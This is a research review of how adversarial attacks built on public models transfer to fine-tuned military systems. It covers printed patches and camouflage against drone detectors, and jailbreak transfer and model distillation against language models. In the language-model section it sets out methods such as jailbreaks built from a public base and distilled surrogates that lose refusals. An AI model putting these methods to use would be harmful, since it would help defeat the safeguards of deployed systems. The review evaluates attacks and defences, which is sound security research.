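An attacker who knew that the target was a version of YOLO could do very well using another version as the surrogate. An attacker who did not know this but happened to choose D-DETR would still have succeeded about three times in four. Knowing the family therefore helped far less against this target than the low success rates for Faster R-CNN might suggest. It helped mainly by keeping the attacker from choosing a poor surrogate.

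Other experiments found that attacks transfer more easily between model families. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer among YOLO versions and between YOLO and Faster R-CNN, in both directions. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) reports that images altered to fool the largest YOLOv8 also misled its smaller versions, Faster R-CNN and two other designs. That attack could make faint changes across the whole image, which gives an attacker more freedom than a patch does. The patch studies disagree more directly, possibly because they made their patches differently. If so, guessing the wrong family could matter less as attack methods improve.

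Transfer between YOLO versions has a practical use in video games. Some cheaters run a public detector on the game's picture to find opponents and aim at them automatically. *Detecting Aimbot Cheaters in MOGs* (2026) describes patches that a game's developer can place on the screen to disrupt this software. Patches made on YOLO11m also worked on newer YOLO versions, and larger patches generally transferred better. The developer is in much the same position as a drone's adversary, who expects a YOLO model but may not know the version. However, the developer's task is easier because the developer controls the pixels and does not have to account for distance or weather.

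Some patches designed for image classifiers barely transfer to detectors. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested such patches on five detectors, and they lowered mean average precision by only 3 to 4 points. When the researchers added image noise, YOLOv8's score fell from 36.7 to 15.9, but the comparison has no column for noise alone, so the noise may have caused most of that loss. An attack prepared on a classifier could have little effect on a detector, even if the attacker knows the detector's backbone.

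*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) made patterns from limited colour palettes, including urban and coastal ones, and applied them to images of people. Across several YOLO designs, the optimised patterns lowered average precision by about 37 percent compared with reference patterns in the same palettes. This comparison is valuable because ordinary camouflage also hides things, so a test against only plain clothing or bare metal overstates the attack's effect.

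These comparisons use detectors that differ in version or design. When a military developer retrains public weights on private images, the resulting model differs from the public one in its training data, so an 87 percent success rate between two YOLO versions does not predict the rate against a retrained model.

### Ships, aerial views and radar

The evidence closest to military use is limited. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes overhead detection as a relatively underexplored target for attacks. None of the transfer experiments described here used infrared images or a detector that an army had fielded.

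For ships, *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (2025) tested patches on the medium (M), small (S) and nano (N) sizes of YOLOv5. The table gives success rates in percent for one of the training methods the paper compares.

| Patch made on | Tested on M | Tested on S | Tested on N |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 49.3 | 36.8 | 38.2 |
| S | 33.1 | 45.7 | 45.2 |
| N | 27.0 | 39.2 | 56.3 |

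A patch made on the small version worked almost as well on the nano version, but a patch made on the nano version was less than half as successful against the medium one. An adversary who knows only that a system uses YOLOv5 therefore has a reason to find out the model's size, and the processor in a captured drone can help with that. Even patches made on the exact model they targeted succeeded only about half the time, so perfect knowledge of the model would not have made these attacks reliable.

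Vehicle camouflage transferred better in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), which edits pictures of vehicles so that their surfaces carry an adversarial pattern. The researchers designed the patterns on two detectors and tested them on others, using COCO and LINZ, a set of aerial images from New Zealand. The patterns lowered detection scores by at least 47 percent on the other detectors. An adversary with no knowledge of the fielded model could apparently seriously degrade its detection. But software applied the patterns to images, and paint on a real vehicle is harder to control.

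*ARMOR* (2026) comes closest to the drone adversary's situation. It studies the detection of cars from a fixed aerial camera and tests defences against two attackers. The first has an open-source pretrained model and can collect training images, and the second also knows the defence and the fine-tuned weights. *ARMOR* treats the first attacker as the more practical threat and the second as a stress test. For simplicity, it assumes the first attacker's images are the same as the defender's, which probably overstates what an adversary could learn about a military dataset.

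Radar measures reflections, which ordinary paint may not affect. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulated metal reflectors placed around a target to confuse software that recognises objects in radar images. A layout designed on a small network called AConvNet fooled another network, AlexNet, 76.9 percent of the time, more often than a layout designed on AlexNet itself. Layouts designed on other networks transferred less successfully, and MobileNetV2 was the hardest network to fool, whichever surrogate was used to design the layout.

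In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) fooled radar recognition models by slightly warping the images. They noted that such models rely too heavily on the background, which an adversary could perhaps exploit by changing the ground around a vehicle. However, their attack warps the finished image, so an army would have to reproduce the effect with real objects.

### Backbones trained to resist attack

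A developer can also start from a backbone that has undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples. Zheng and colleagues tested a public backbone pretrained this way on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In their main experiment, the attack's success rates with ordinary backbones were above 90 percent. With the adversarially trained backbone, the rate fell well below 30 percent when the developer retrained all the weights, and below 45 percent with LoRA. The protection held even though the attacker could change each pixel by up to 10 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, while the backbone had been trained against changes of at most 8.

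The reduction in transfer is large, and it does not depend on secrecy, because the attacker had the same robust backbone as the developer. But the attacker used methods designed for ordinary backbones and did not develop a method for the robust one. The tests also used classifiers, so a robust backbone might help a detector less.

Adversarial training needs much more computing than ordinary training because the software has to compute attacks on the training images as it goes. A developer can avoid this extra computing by downloading a robust backbone. Training for robustness during fine-tuning requires it and may also reduce accuracy. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned three backbones on CIFAR-10 and trained each against either their own attack or an older one called PAP. The DINO model trained against their attack scored 89 percent on unaltered images, compared with 98 percent for the one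 trained against PAP, while the MAE model lost almost no accuracy.

The same test showed why a defender must test against an attacker who adapts. The DINO model trained against PAP kept 98 percent accuracy when the attacker used PAP, but only 24 percent when the attacker switched to the newer attack. Training against the newer attack kept accuracy at 88 percent or more under both, but both attacks were built from the public backbone. An attacker who had the hardened weights, for example from a captured drone, could have tried a stronger attack.

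Zhou and colleagues tested a simpler way for the attacker to adapt. Adversarial training slightly weakened their faint, picture-wide disturbance, but making the disturbance stronger restored its effect. The training did not weaken their patch at all. An army painting its own vehicles has little need to keep the pattern faint, so protection against changes of a few steps in each pixel's value may be of limited use.

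Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) give a clearer example of this tradeoff in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*. They report that Gen-AF, an earlier method of robust fine-tuning, raised accuracy under attack from 35.6 to 62.3 percent but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 82.0 to 68.7 percent. If all errors are equally harmful, Gen-AF is worth using only when at least a third of the images contain an attack. Few military systems would encounter attacks that often, although an army might accept the loss of accuracy if an attack could make the system fail at a critical moment.

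Robust models might also help attackers. Awad, Akrm and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, ask whether adversarial examples made on robust models transfer better to other models. The paper's subtitle, *How Robust Models Become Better Attackers*, suggests that they do. If so, a public robust backbone could protect the developers who adopt it while giving adversaries a better surrogate for attacking those who do not.

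### Combining unlike models

If two backbones have different weaknesses, an attack computed on one should be less likely to fool both. Lei, Yang and Zhang built a defence, ZePAD, on this idea. The developer takes two public backbones that learned by different methods and hardens them by adversarial training, and trains a third only on ordinary local images. Each model gives an answer and a confidence level. The local model tends to be more confident on ordinary images and the hardened models on altered ones, so ZePAD uses confidence to decide which answer to use.

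The paper reports robustness gains of up to 73.86 percent, with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy. For backbones pretrained on CIFAR-10, the average change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.1 percentage points on STL-10 to a gain of 28 points on photographs of house numbers. A gain that large probably comes from the third model, which could learn about house numbers directly, rather than from the defence itself. A developer who already retrains every layer on private images should expect a smaller improvement.

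ZePAD runs three backbones for each image. A server that analyses satellite photographs could do this, but a cheap drone whose processor can barely run one small detector could not. The developer also has to obtain two suitable backbones and harden both, which reduces the savings from reuse. The experiments covered classification, and a detector would also need a way to reconcile bounding boxes that do not match.

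The paper's threat model describes an attacker who prepares examples on public backbones but has neither the hardened weights nor the rule for combining answers. An adversary who learned which two public backbones the developer had combined could look for a single disturbance that fools both, or try to make whichever model is wrong the more confident one. Combining models would still make the search harder, but the value of doing so depends on how well the defence withstands that adversary.

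A failed attack from one surrogate would not be enough to show that a remedy works. In tests of deepfake detectors, Mamede and colleagues found that a low success rate from one surrogate, or a low average over many, could hide weaknesses that another surrogate exposed. A developer testing any of these remedies should therefore try several surrogates and record the most damaging result as well as the average.

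## Laboratory experiments on language models and commercial services

Text reaches a language model almost exactly as its author typed it, whereas weather, distance and the camera lens affect how a patch on a vehicle appears to a drone's detector. A military model that summarises intercepted messages, field reports or web pages may take in text written by an adversary. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give the example of Primer Technologies, a defence contractor that advertises software for automatically generating targeting reports from public sources.

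The adversary might want the model to file a report under the wrong heading, leave a fact out of a summary or obey an instruction hidden in a document. Most recent experiments instead test jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer a harmful request it should refuse. These experiments can show whether a weakness survives fine-tuning, but their success rates do not measure how often an adversary could corrupt a summary.

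### Fine-tuned language models and their public bases

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test, in *One Leak Away*. They started with eight public chat models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and Baichuan families, with 7 to 13 billion weights each. They fine-tuned each model separately on five public datasets of general instructions, programming or mathematics, producing 40 fine-tuned models. The simulated attacker had the base models but could neither inspect nor query the fine-tuned ones. An input counted as a success only if it worked on both the base model and its fine-tuned version.

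The team ran one older attack method, GCG, at three levels of knowledge, which gives a fairly clean measure of what the base is worth:

| What the attacker had | Average success rate (percent) |
|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model itself | 50 |
| Its public base | 22 |
| Two other public models | 9 |

These averages leave out the descendants of Llama 2 7B, because the "other" models were Llama 2 7B itself and a close relative. Having the right base model more than doubled the success rate, but the attack still succeeded less than half as often as one using the final weights. Knowing only the model family would have helped little. Inputs made on the two small Llama 2 models worked on descendants of Llama 2 13B 0.6 percent of the time, compared with 9.4 percent for inputs made on Llama 2 13B itself.

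Tan and colleagues then developed a stronger method that needed only the base model and fine-tuned copies of it, which an attacker could make privately. Its success rate averaged 76 percent and ranged from 63 to 89 percent across the eight base models, well above what GCG achieved with the fine-tuned weights. The attacker's copies shared the target's training settings, which favors the method somewhat, although the team reports that changing the learning rate or the length of training made little difference.

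The stronger method also reduced the disadvantage of guessing the wrong base model. Inputs made on the wrong base often succeeded more than 60 percent of the time, and those made on the worst source, Llama 2 13B, averaged about 37 percent. The right base usually gave the best result, but inputs made on Qwen-7B worked better on a descendant of DeepSeek's model than on Qwen's own descendant. An attacker using the stronger method could therefore do better with the wrong base than one using an older method with the right base.

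Military fine-tuning may change a model more than these experiments did. Tan and colleagues trained only once on each of their five datasets, which held between 8,000 and 80,000 examples, while EdgeRunner AI used 1.6 million records for its military assistant. The stronger method also worked 52 to 64 percent of the time on models with 70 billion weights, but the researchers trained those models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not hold for large models whose developers retrain all the weights.

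### Misclassified text and ordinary mistakes

Misclassification is closer to what an adversary would want from a system that sorts messages. *To Transfer or Not to Transfer* (2020) studied text classifiers that use a public model to turn words or sentences into features. The attacker knew the public model but not the layers the developer had added, and could still produce texts that the classifier put in a wrong class of the attacker's choice.

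*Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) found a limit to this. Its attack used short phrases that cause errors when added to a text. The phrases worked on classifiers that keep the public model's original fill-in-the-blank format, even when they came from a different public model. On classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning, they did barely better than random words, because the training had greatly shifted the features the classifier uses. As with images, retraining can stop a simple attack from transferring. The study did not find a better attack on these classifiers, but given the later results on chat models, one may exist.

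Fine-tuning can also make a model easier to attack directly. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) found that attack success rose after further training in most cases, especially for smaller models. On a hate speech dataset, GPT-2's accuracy improved by an average of 3.67 percent while the attack success rate rose by 20.4 percent, a change that a developer who checks only accuracy could miss. The attacks were not developed on a public base model, so the results do not show whether fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses from one.

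Language models also make the same mistakes when nobody is trying to cause them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent by chance. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 percentage points, and sharing a developer added about 7. Accurate models tended to agree on wrong answers even when they shared neither. On a second set of questions, two closely related models, a Llama 3.2 model that handles images and a text-only Llama 3.1 model, gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time when both were wrong.

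Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a shared family matters so little on average. If two models accept false claims at rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, the share of false claims that both accept is

p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance. In tests that read the models' verdicts from their internal signals, the correlation averaged 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families. For two models that each accept 20 percent of false claims, the formula gives a shared error rate of 9.8 percent in the first case and 8.2 percent in the second. The measured averages were 9.8 and 8.9 percent.

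Commercial models also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, though the models may have seen some of the answers in training. An adversary may therefore learn a good deal from another company's model about which false reports are likely to mislead a military model. Such a model is a less reliable guide to inputs designed to exploit particular weights, as the 0.6 percent result for Llama 2 13B shows.

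### Public image encoders in vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. Developers often build one by joining a public image encoder to a language model through a few connecting layers. LLaVA, for example, combines LLaMA with the encoder from CLIP, a public model trained to match images with text. If a military developer trains only the language part, the encoder stays identical to the public file, as a detector's frozen backbone does.

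Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, tested whether attack images made on a public model still work as a developer retrains more of it. They fine-tuned two sizes of the public model Qwen2-VL in four ways, from training only the language part to training the whole model. Images made on the unmodified model often failed after full fine-tuning. A method that allowed for changes in the encoder's weights succeeded more than 86 percent of the time across the fine-tuned versions, including some that the team had trained to be safer.

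This attacker could change every pixel without limit and also wrote the question that accompanied the image. An adversary who plants a photograph online cannot choose what an analyst asks about it, so the 86 percent rate is probably too high for that case. The method did less well on text, averaging about 25 percent when Tan and colleagues adapted it to language models.

Having the right base model may matter more for attacks that use images than for those that use text. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which jailbreak images transferred poorly between vision-language models of different designs, even when the attacker had prepared the images on several models at once. The images transferred better between very similar models.

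For other kinds of attack, CLIP is a useful surrogate even if the target does not contain it. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used it as the only surrogate against image models unrelated to CLIP. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes weaknesses in CLIP that also affect vision-language models. An adversary would probably try CLIP first anyway, so confirming that a military system uses it might not help much.

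*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tested attacks on image encoders against eight vision-language models. It reports that direct transfer from public surrogates is less effective against closed commercial models, because those models differ more from the surrogates. Its tests on commercial models therefore combined several surrogates and varied the input images during the attack.

### Copying a closed service through its answers

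An adversary who tries inputs on the civilian version of a closed model risks alerting the vendor and cannot use the model's weights to compute an attack. Preparing the inputs on an open-weight model can avoid both problems. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) found that such inputs do not work consistently on proprietary models because they fit the source model's weights too closely.

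The adversary can instead use distillation to make the open model (the "student") more like the closed one (the "teacher"). Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether this produces a better surrogate. For each of three pairs of models, they collected the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and trained a student from a different family on them. They asked the teacher no harmful questions, which might have alerted a real vendor.

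To measure similarity, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each one in each model's internal representation. If G and G′ are the two resulting sets of neighbour pairs, the similarity is

|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|,

the share of all the pairs that appear in both. Distillation raised it from 0.28 to 0.42 when Google's Gemma 2 27B taught Qwen2.5 14B, and by 0.10 to 0.12 for the other two pairs. Jailbreaks made on the students then worked better on the teachers than jailbreaks made on the same models before distillation. Distilling within a family had almost no effect on similarity, perhaps because such models already share training data. An adversary who already has a close relative of the target may therefore gain little from collecting its answers.

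*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes a distinction made in earlier research between copying a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs and copying its answers even on adversarial ones. An adversary looking for weaknesses needs the second kind of copy. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) cites one case in which a copy and its original had similar vulnerabilities to adversarial examples, but the case appears in a discussion of BERT-based models, which are much smaller than today's chat models.

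Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, show that copies of a model can be about equally accurate but differ widely in how closely they imitate the original. They used six methods to copy Llama 3.3 70B into a model with 8 billion weights, with 1,000 queries each. One copy answered 61 percent of test questions correctly, but its free-form answers scored only 0.07 for similarity to the original's, where 1 is a perfect match. Another copy answered 59 percent correctly and scored 0.35 for similarity. More queries did not reliably help, and with 10,000 the similarity score fell sharply for two of the four methods tested at that size.

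The same benchmark suggests that a vendor could easily miss the copying. Two detectors recognised the traffic from a method that generates its own follow-up questions, but queries drawn from ordinary public datasets looked largely like normal use.

A copy can fail to reproduce the original model's refusals. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) spent about $12 copying Meditron-7B, a medical model, into Llama 3 8B. They trained the copy on 25,000 harmless answers, and it reproduced much of Meditron's medical skill. But it gave unsafe answers to 86 percent of hostile prompts, compared with 66 percent for Meditron and 46 percent for Llama 3 before the training. A jailbreak that works on such a copy could easily fail on the original. Angell and colleagues partly avoided this problem by including the student model's own refusals in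 its training. Missing refusals would matter less to an adversary who wants to distort a summary, since the military model has no reason to refuse to write one.

Rare weaknesses are probably hard to copy for a related reason. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) trained a tiny teacher model to write "tha" instead of "the", and the student model learned the mistake. But "the" is so common that the student was exposed to the error many times. A weakness that appears only with strange inputs would seldom show up in a teacher's ordinary answers. The student could acquire it only indirectly, by coming to represent text in a way similar to the teacher, as Angell and colleagues' student models apparently did.

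Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that adversaries don't need to breach Pentagon systems because they can extract the logic of the commercial models on which those systems are built. Elbaum is concerned that rivals will gain equally capable models. There is less evidence that they would also gain good surrogates for developing attacks. Angell and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Jahan and Sun all used open-weight models as the originals, and only Angell and colleagues tested whether attacks developed on the copy worked on the original.

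### What separates a military deployment from the public service

A military may run a different version of a commercial model, with its own instructions, filters, documents and training. Tan and colleagues measured how some comparable changes affected their stronger attack. The table shows their results, averaged over the base models in each test. Without any of these changes, the attack succeeded about 75 percent of the time.

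| Change to the fine-tuned model | Success rate after the change (percent) |
|---|---|
| Compression to 8 or 4 bits per weight | 76 or 74 |
| Filter that rejects unnatural text | 75 |
| Safety reminder in the instructions | 72 |
| Further training on human preferences | 67 |
| Examples of refusals in the fine-tuning data | 65 |
| Secret rescaling of the base before fine-tuning | 25 |

Retraining is the defence with the best evidence. It cut the success of the GCG attack by more than half and made many attack images prepared on the public Qwen2-VL fail, but the stronger attack methods regained most of their lost success. Elbaum proposes feeding commercial models fresh data from the theatre of war, mainly to make them more useful. Regular updates might also make attacks prepared on the public version less effective, although none of these experiments measured the effect of repeated retraining.

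The effect of a version difference is harder to judge, because no experiment here compared a civilian service with its military version. Attacks usually transferred less well when the attacker used the wrong open-weight base model, but two releases of the same commercial model may be much more alike than Llama and Qwen are. It is therefore an assumption that a version gap protects the military system.

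The safety reminder, the closest test of how different instructions affect transfer, helped only slightly. Military instructions could be longer and cover quite different tasks, and their effect on transfer is unknown. The result for filters is also narrow. The filter failed because the attack's text looked natural, whereas a similar filter stopped all the standard gibberish prompts that Tsai and colleagues used for fingerprinting. Angell and colleagues recommend checking a model's inputs and outputs with separate classifiers, because developers can update these without retraining the model. They did not test whether such classifiers stop transferred attacks.

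Private documents are only assumed to protect a model from attack. The adversary cannot test an attack alongside classified reports, and genuine reports might contradict a planted one. But a system that searches for documents and passes them to the model could include the adversary's text.

Tan and colleagues devised the secret rescaling as a defence. Before fine-tuning, the developer reorders and rescales the base model's weights without changing its answers. An input that fools the public base model would also fool the rescaled one, so the protection must arise during fine-tuning, which changes a rescaled network differently. The protection may therefore depend on the training settings. The team found no noticeable loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

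The values used for the rescaling serve as a secret key. When the attacker guessed keys at random, the best of ten guesses succeeded about 30 percent of the time on average, and each guess took about 12 hours on a graphics processor. The developer can generate a new key instantly but has to fine-tune the model again to use it. Tan and colleagues concede that an attacker who obtained the protected weights could approximate the key, so the defence suits a guarded server better than a laptop that an enemy might capture. Applying the defence also requires access to the base model's weights, which a military customer of a closed service does not normally have, so the vendor would have to apply it.

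## Physical trials and battlefield observation

Most of the vision attacks described so far exist only as changes to image files. Outdoors, distance limits how much of a pattern a drone's camera can record. An object of width L at distance d appears

L<sub>px</sub> = fL/d

pixels wide, where f is the focal length of the lens, measured in pixels. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, simulated a wide-angle drone camera with an f of about 711. From 40 metres up, such a camera records a two-metre patch as roughly 36 pixels across. Their patch was 256 dots wide, so each pixel averaged about seven dots in each direction and the finest detail disappeared. From 122 metres, a patch 1.2 metres wide would span only seven pixels.

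### Full-size vehicles filmed from above

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a field test of adversarial patches by a team mostly from RAND. A drone filmed a Jeep driving around a desert property in California, usually from 400 feet (122 metres). The team fixed printed patches up to four feet square to the Jeep and laid others along its route. They tested the patches against Faster R-CNN, a public detector trained on COCO, both as downloaded and in three versions, each fine-tuned on a different set of overhead images.

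The team ran all four versions on every image that contained a patch, so they tested each patch against the model it was designed on and against closely related models. They found no frame in which a patch worked.

The patches had worked on image files. For the version trained on low-altitude drone images, the smaller patch cut mean average precision from 0.71 to 0.14 and the larger one to 0.02, while random patterns of the same sizes left it at 0.71. A patch pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked, so the desert itself was not the problem. When the team photographed printed patches up close with a phone, the detector reported objects that weren't there, as intended.

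Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the patches failed because of scale. In a digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5 percent of its size removed its effect. They had designed most of the patches at a fixed size, but varying the size while designing some of them did not help. Two of the four detectors also scored 0.05 or less on overhead images even without a patch, and a military developer would probably field something better. But the patches failed even on the models they were designed on, so in this trial an adversary would have gained nothing from having the exact weights or from knowing only the public starting point.

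Attackers had much more success in an earlier trial, conducted from a lower altitude. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) put printed sheets measuring about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of real cars and, in other tests, laid long strips on the ground around them. They used the YOLOv3 detector, pretrained on COCO and fine-tuned on overhead images of cars, and measured its objectness score, which is its confidence that a box contains any object.

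| Place and height | Position of the patch | Average score with the patch, as a percentage of the score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Street, about 40 m | Roof (six tests) | 20–34 |
| Street, about 40 m | Ground around the car (two tests) | 43 and 75 |
| Car park, about 60 m | Roof (three tests) | 21, 51 and 75 |

On the street, a car that normally scored 0.9 would have averaged between 0.18 and 0.31 with a patch on its roof, low enough for a detector with a threshold of 0.5 to miss it. In the car park test where the patch worked least well, the car would have averaged 0.67, and the detector would usually still have found it. On the street, the roof patches worked on moving cars nearly as well as on parked ones, and in shade as well as in sun.

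The heights come from *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. It reports the same physical results as Du and colleagues and credits them, so the two papers count as one trial.

Du and colleagues gave their attacker strong advantages. The attacker had the detector's final weights and designed each patch using footage of the same street or car park where the team later tested it. The trial shows that a white-box attack can still work when the patch is printed and viewed from 40 metres away. The team did not try the patches on a second detector, so the trial does not show whether they transfer to other models.

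The physical tests also lacked a comparison with a random pattern. Digital tests in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* suggest that this is a serious omission. On images of the street, the detector's mean average precision was 56 percent with no patch, 20 percent with a random pattern on the roof and 6 percent with an optimised one. A random pattern, which an adversary can make without any knowledge of the model, therefore caused 36 points of the 50-point drop.

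Neither paper tested patches in real rain, snow or fog. Simulated weather reduced the roof patch's effect on the objectness score from 73 to 64 percent. It weakened the detector more than the patch, lowering mean average precision without any patch from 56 to 34 percent.

### Scale models

Trials with full-size vehicles are expensive and need aviation permits, so researchers often use model cars. A 1:18 model photographed from 2 metres appears as large as a real car seen from 36 metres. The model does not reproduce haze, vibration or the way sunlight reflects from a full-size panel.

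Shrestha and colleagues measured which colours their printer could reproduce and designed a decal using only those. They put printed decals on two die-cast vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal. In 21 pairs, the effective altitude was within the range they had simulated, about 21 to 49 metres. RetinaNet, a public detector that they had fine-tuned and used to design the decal, found the vehicle in all 21 even with the decal on.

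A run of 21 failures does not prove that the decal never works. The highest success rate compatible with it, at 95 percent confidence, is

p<sub>max</sub> = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/21</sup> = 0.133.

The decal succeeded in 12.1 percent of comparable simulated views. At that rate, there are too few photographs to tell whether it does worse in reality. The team estimates that about 100 pairs would be enough. The decal's one physical success came at the closest distance, which was shorter than any distance simulated.

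Their simulation is more informative because it compared the optimised decal with an ordinary printed design of the same size. The table gives the percentage of vehicles that each detector found in the clean image but missed in the altered one.

| Detector | Ordinary design | Optimised decal |
|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet (used to design the decal) | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| FCOS | 4.9 | 5.3 |
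| YOLOv8n | 3.7 | 4.1 |

Optimisation added 1.7 percentage points on RetinaNet and 1.8 on Faster R-CNN, which was not used in the design. The effect transferred fully between the two detectors, but it was very small.

The decal did better against SegFormer-B0, a model that labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The team had also used this model to design the decal. When viewed from nearly overhead, the decal succeeded 69 percent of the time between 19 and 30 metres, 18 percent between 30 and 40 metres, and 4 percent above 50 metres.

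Part of the reason is that one decal has to work in every view. When the team designed a separate patch for each of 24 images, with no limits on colour, the patches erased an average of 47 percent of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch. A single unrestricted patch for all vehicles and views erased 6.5 percent, and the printable decal erased 3 percent. Many of the high success rates in laboratory studies come from disturbances tailored to one image, which cannot be applied to a real vehicle.

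Patterns that cover the whole vehicle have produced better results. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a camouflage film designed to fool several models at once, applied to a 1:18 scale vehicle. The film succeeded 66 to 73 percent of the time against three groups of models, including both convolutional networks and vision transformers. These rates were lower than in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes did not match the real ones. If the film worked similarly well on a full-size truck seen from the air, an attacker would gain little from knowing the exact detector.

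*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* tested its patterns physically by projecting them onto small model vehicles, and Faster R-CNN's confidence clearly fell. But a projector adds light and can make colours that paint cannot. *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (2024) used a two-centimetre patch on a model car, photographed to imitate a height of 30 to 60 metres. Its patch, coloured to match grass, reduced YOLOv5's mean average precision to 27.4, compared with 30.8 for an earlier design. The attacker had designed the patch on the same detector, so this was another white-box test.

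*VFACamou* (2026) has the most direct evidence that an adversarial pattern can still transfer between detectors when filmed by a real aerial camera, although the target was a person. The researchers designed a pattern using Faster R-CNN, printed it on a shirt and trousers, and filmed the wearer from a drone. They ran the footage through Faster R-CNN and four other detectors, including YOLOv8, and report that the pattern stayed effective as pose, angle and distance changed.

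Results also conflict on patterns placed beside a target instead of on it. *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that such patterns transfer well between aerial detectors. In the trial by Du and colleagues, strips on the ground beat roof patches in digital tests but did worse outdoors, where small errors in placement matter more.

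### What the trials leave open

None of these trials measured how much a public component helps an adversary in the field. That would require at least three patterns for the same truck, one designed on the fielded model, one on the public model it was built from and one on an unrelated model. Researchers would then film all three from the air, along with a truck in ordinary camouflage. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) does part of this, using 1:24 model cars to test patterns designed on YOLOv3 against other public detectors. However, it uses every detector in its original COCO-trained form, which a military developer would have retrained.

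Ukrainian target recognition also works at short distances, from an average of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions, according to CSIS. A longer lens can make up for distance, so the number of pixels on the target matters more than how far away it is. An attack drone flies towards its target, so a pattern that is a blur at 1 kilometre may become effective at 40 metres. By then, however, the drone's tracker may already have locked on and no longer need the detector to recognise a truck.

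The trials therefore support a narrower conclusion than the digital experiments. Printed patterns can defeat a detector from a few tens of metres away when the attacker has its weights, and some have also worked against other detectors in tests on scale models or clothing. Small patches have mostly failed when viewed from higher up, regardless of what the attacker knew about the detector.

### Decoys and camouflage in Ukraine

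CSIS names decoys and camouflage as one of the most pressing difficulties for automatic target recognition in Ukraine. Both armies use inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, which confuse algorithms and human operators. In the same study, CSIS says that AI software can detect decoys and camouflaged equipment that deceive the human eye. The two statements may apply to different decoys and software, but CSIS gives no detection rates for either.

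An inflatable tank works because it looks like a tank, so its makers do not need to know whether a person, a YOLO model or another network will examine the image. Armies used dummy tanks long before neural networks existed. A decoy's success against AI is therefore not evidence that the deceiver knew anything about the model. A pattern on a vehicle that defeated one model but not other models or human observers would be much better evidence of such knowledge.

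### Tyres on bombers

The Aviationist's *Satellite Imagery Shows Russian Tu-95 Bomber Covered With Car Tires* (2023) was an early report that Russian crews had laid car tyres across the wings and part of the fuselage of at least one strategic bomber at the Engels-2 air base. Tyres later appeared on other types of aircraft.

The tyres may have been meant to protect the aircraft physically against drones or to confuse cruise missiles. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG missiles, which compare an infrared picture of the target with stored images as they approach. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* suggested that tyres might break up an aircraft's heat pattern and interfere with the match, but said that nobody knew how well this worked.

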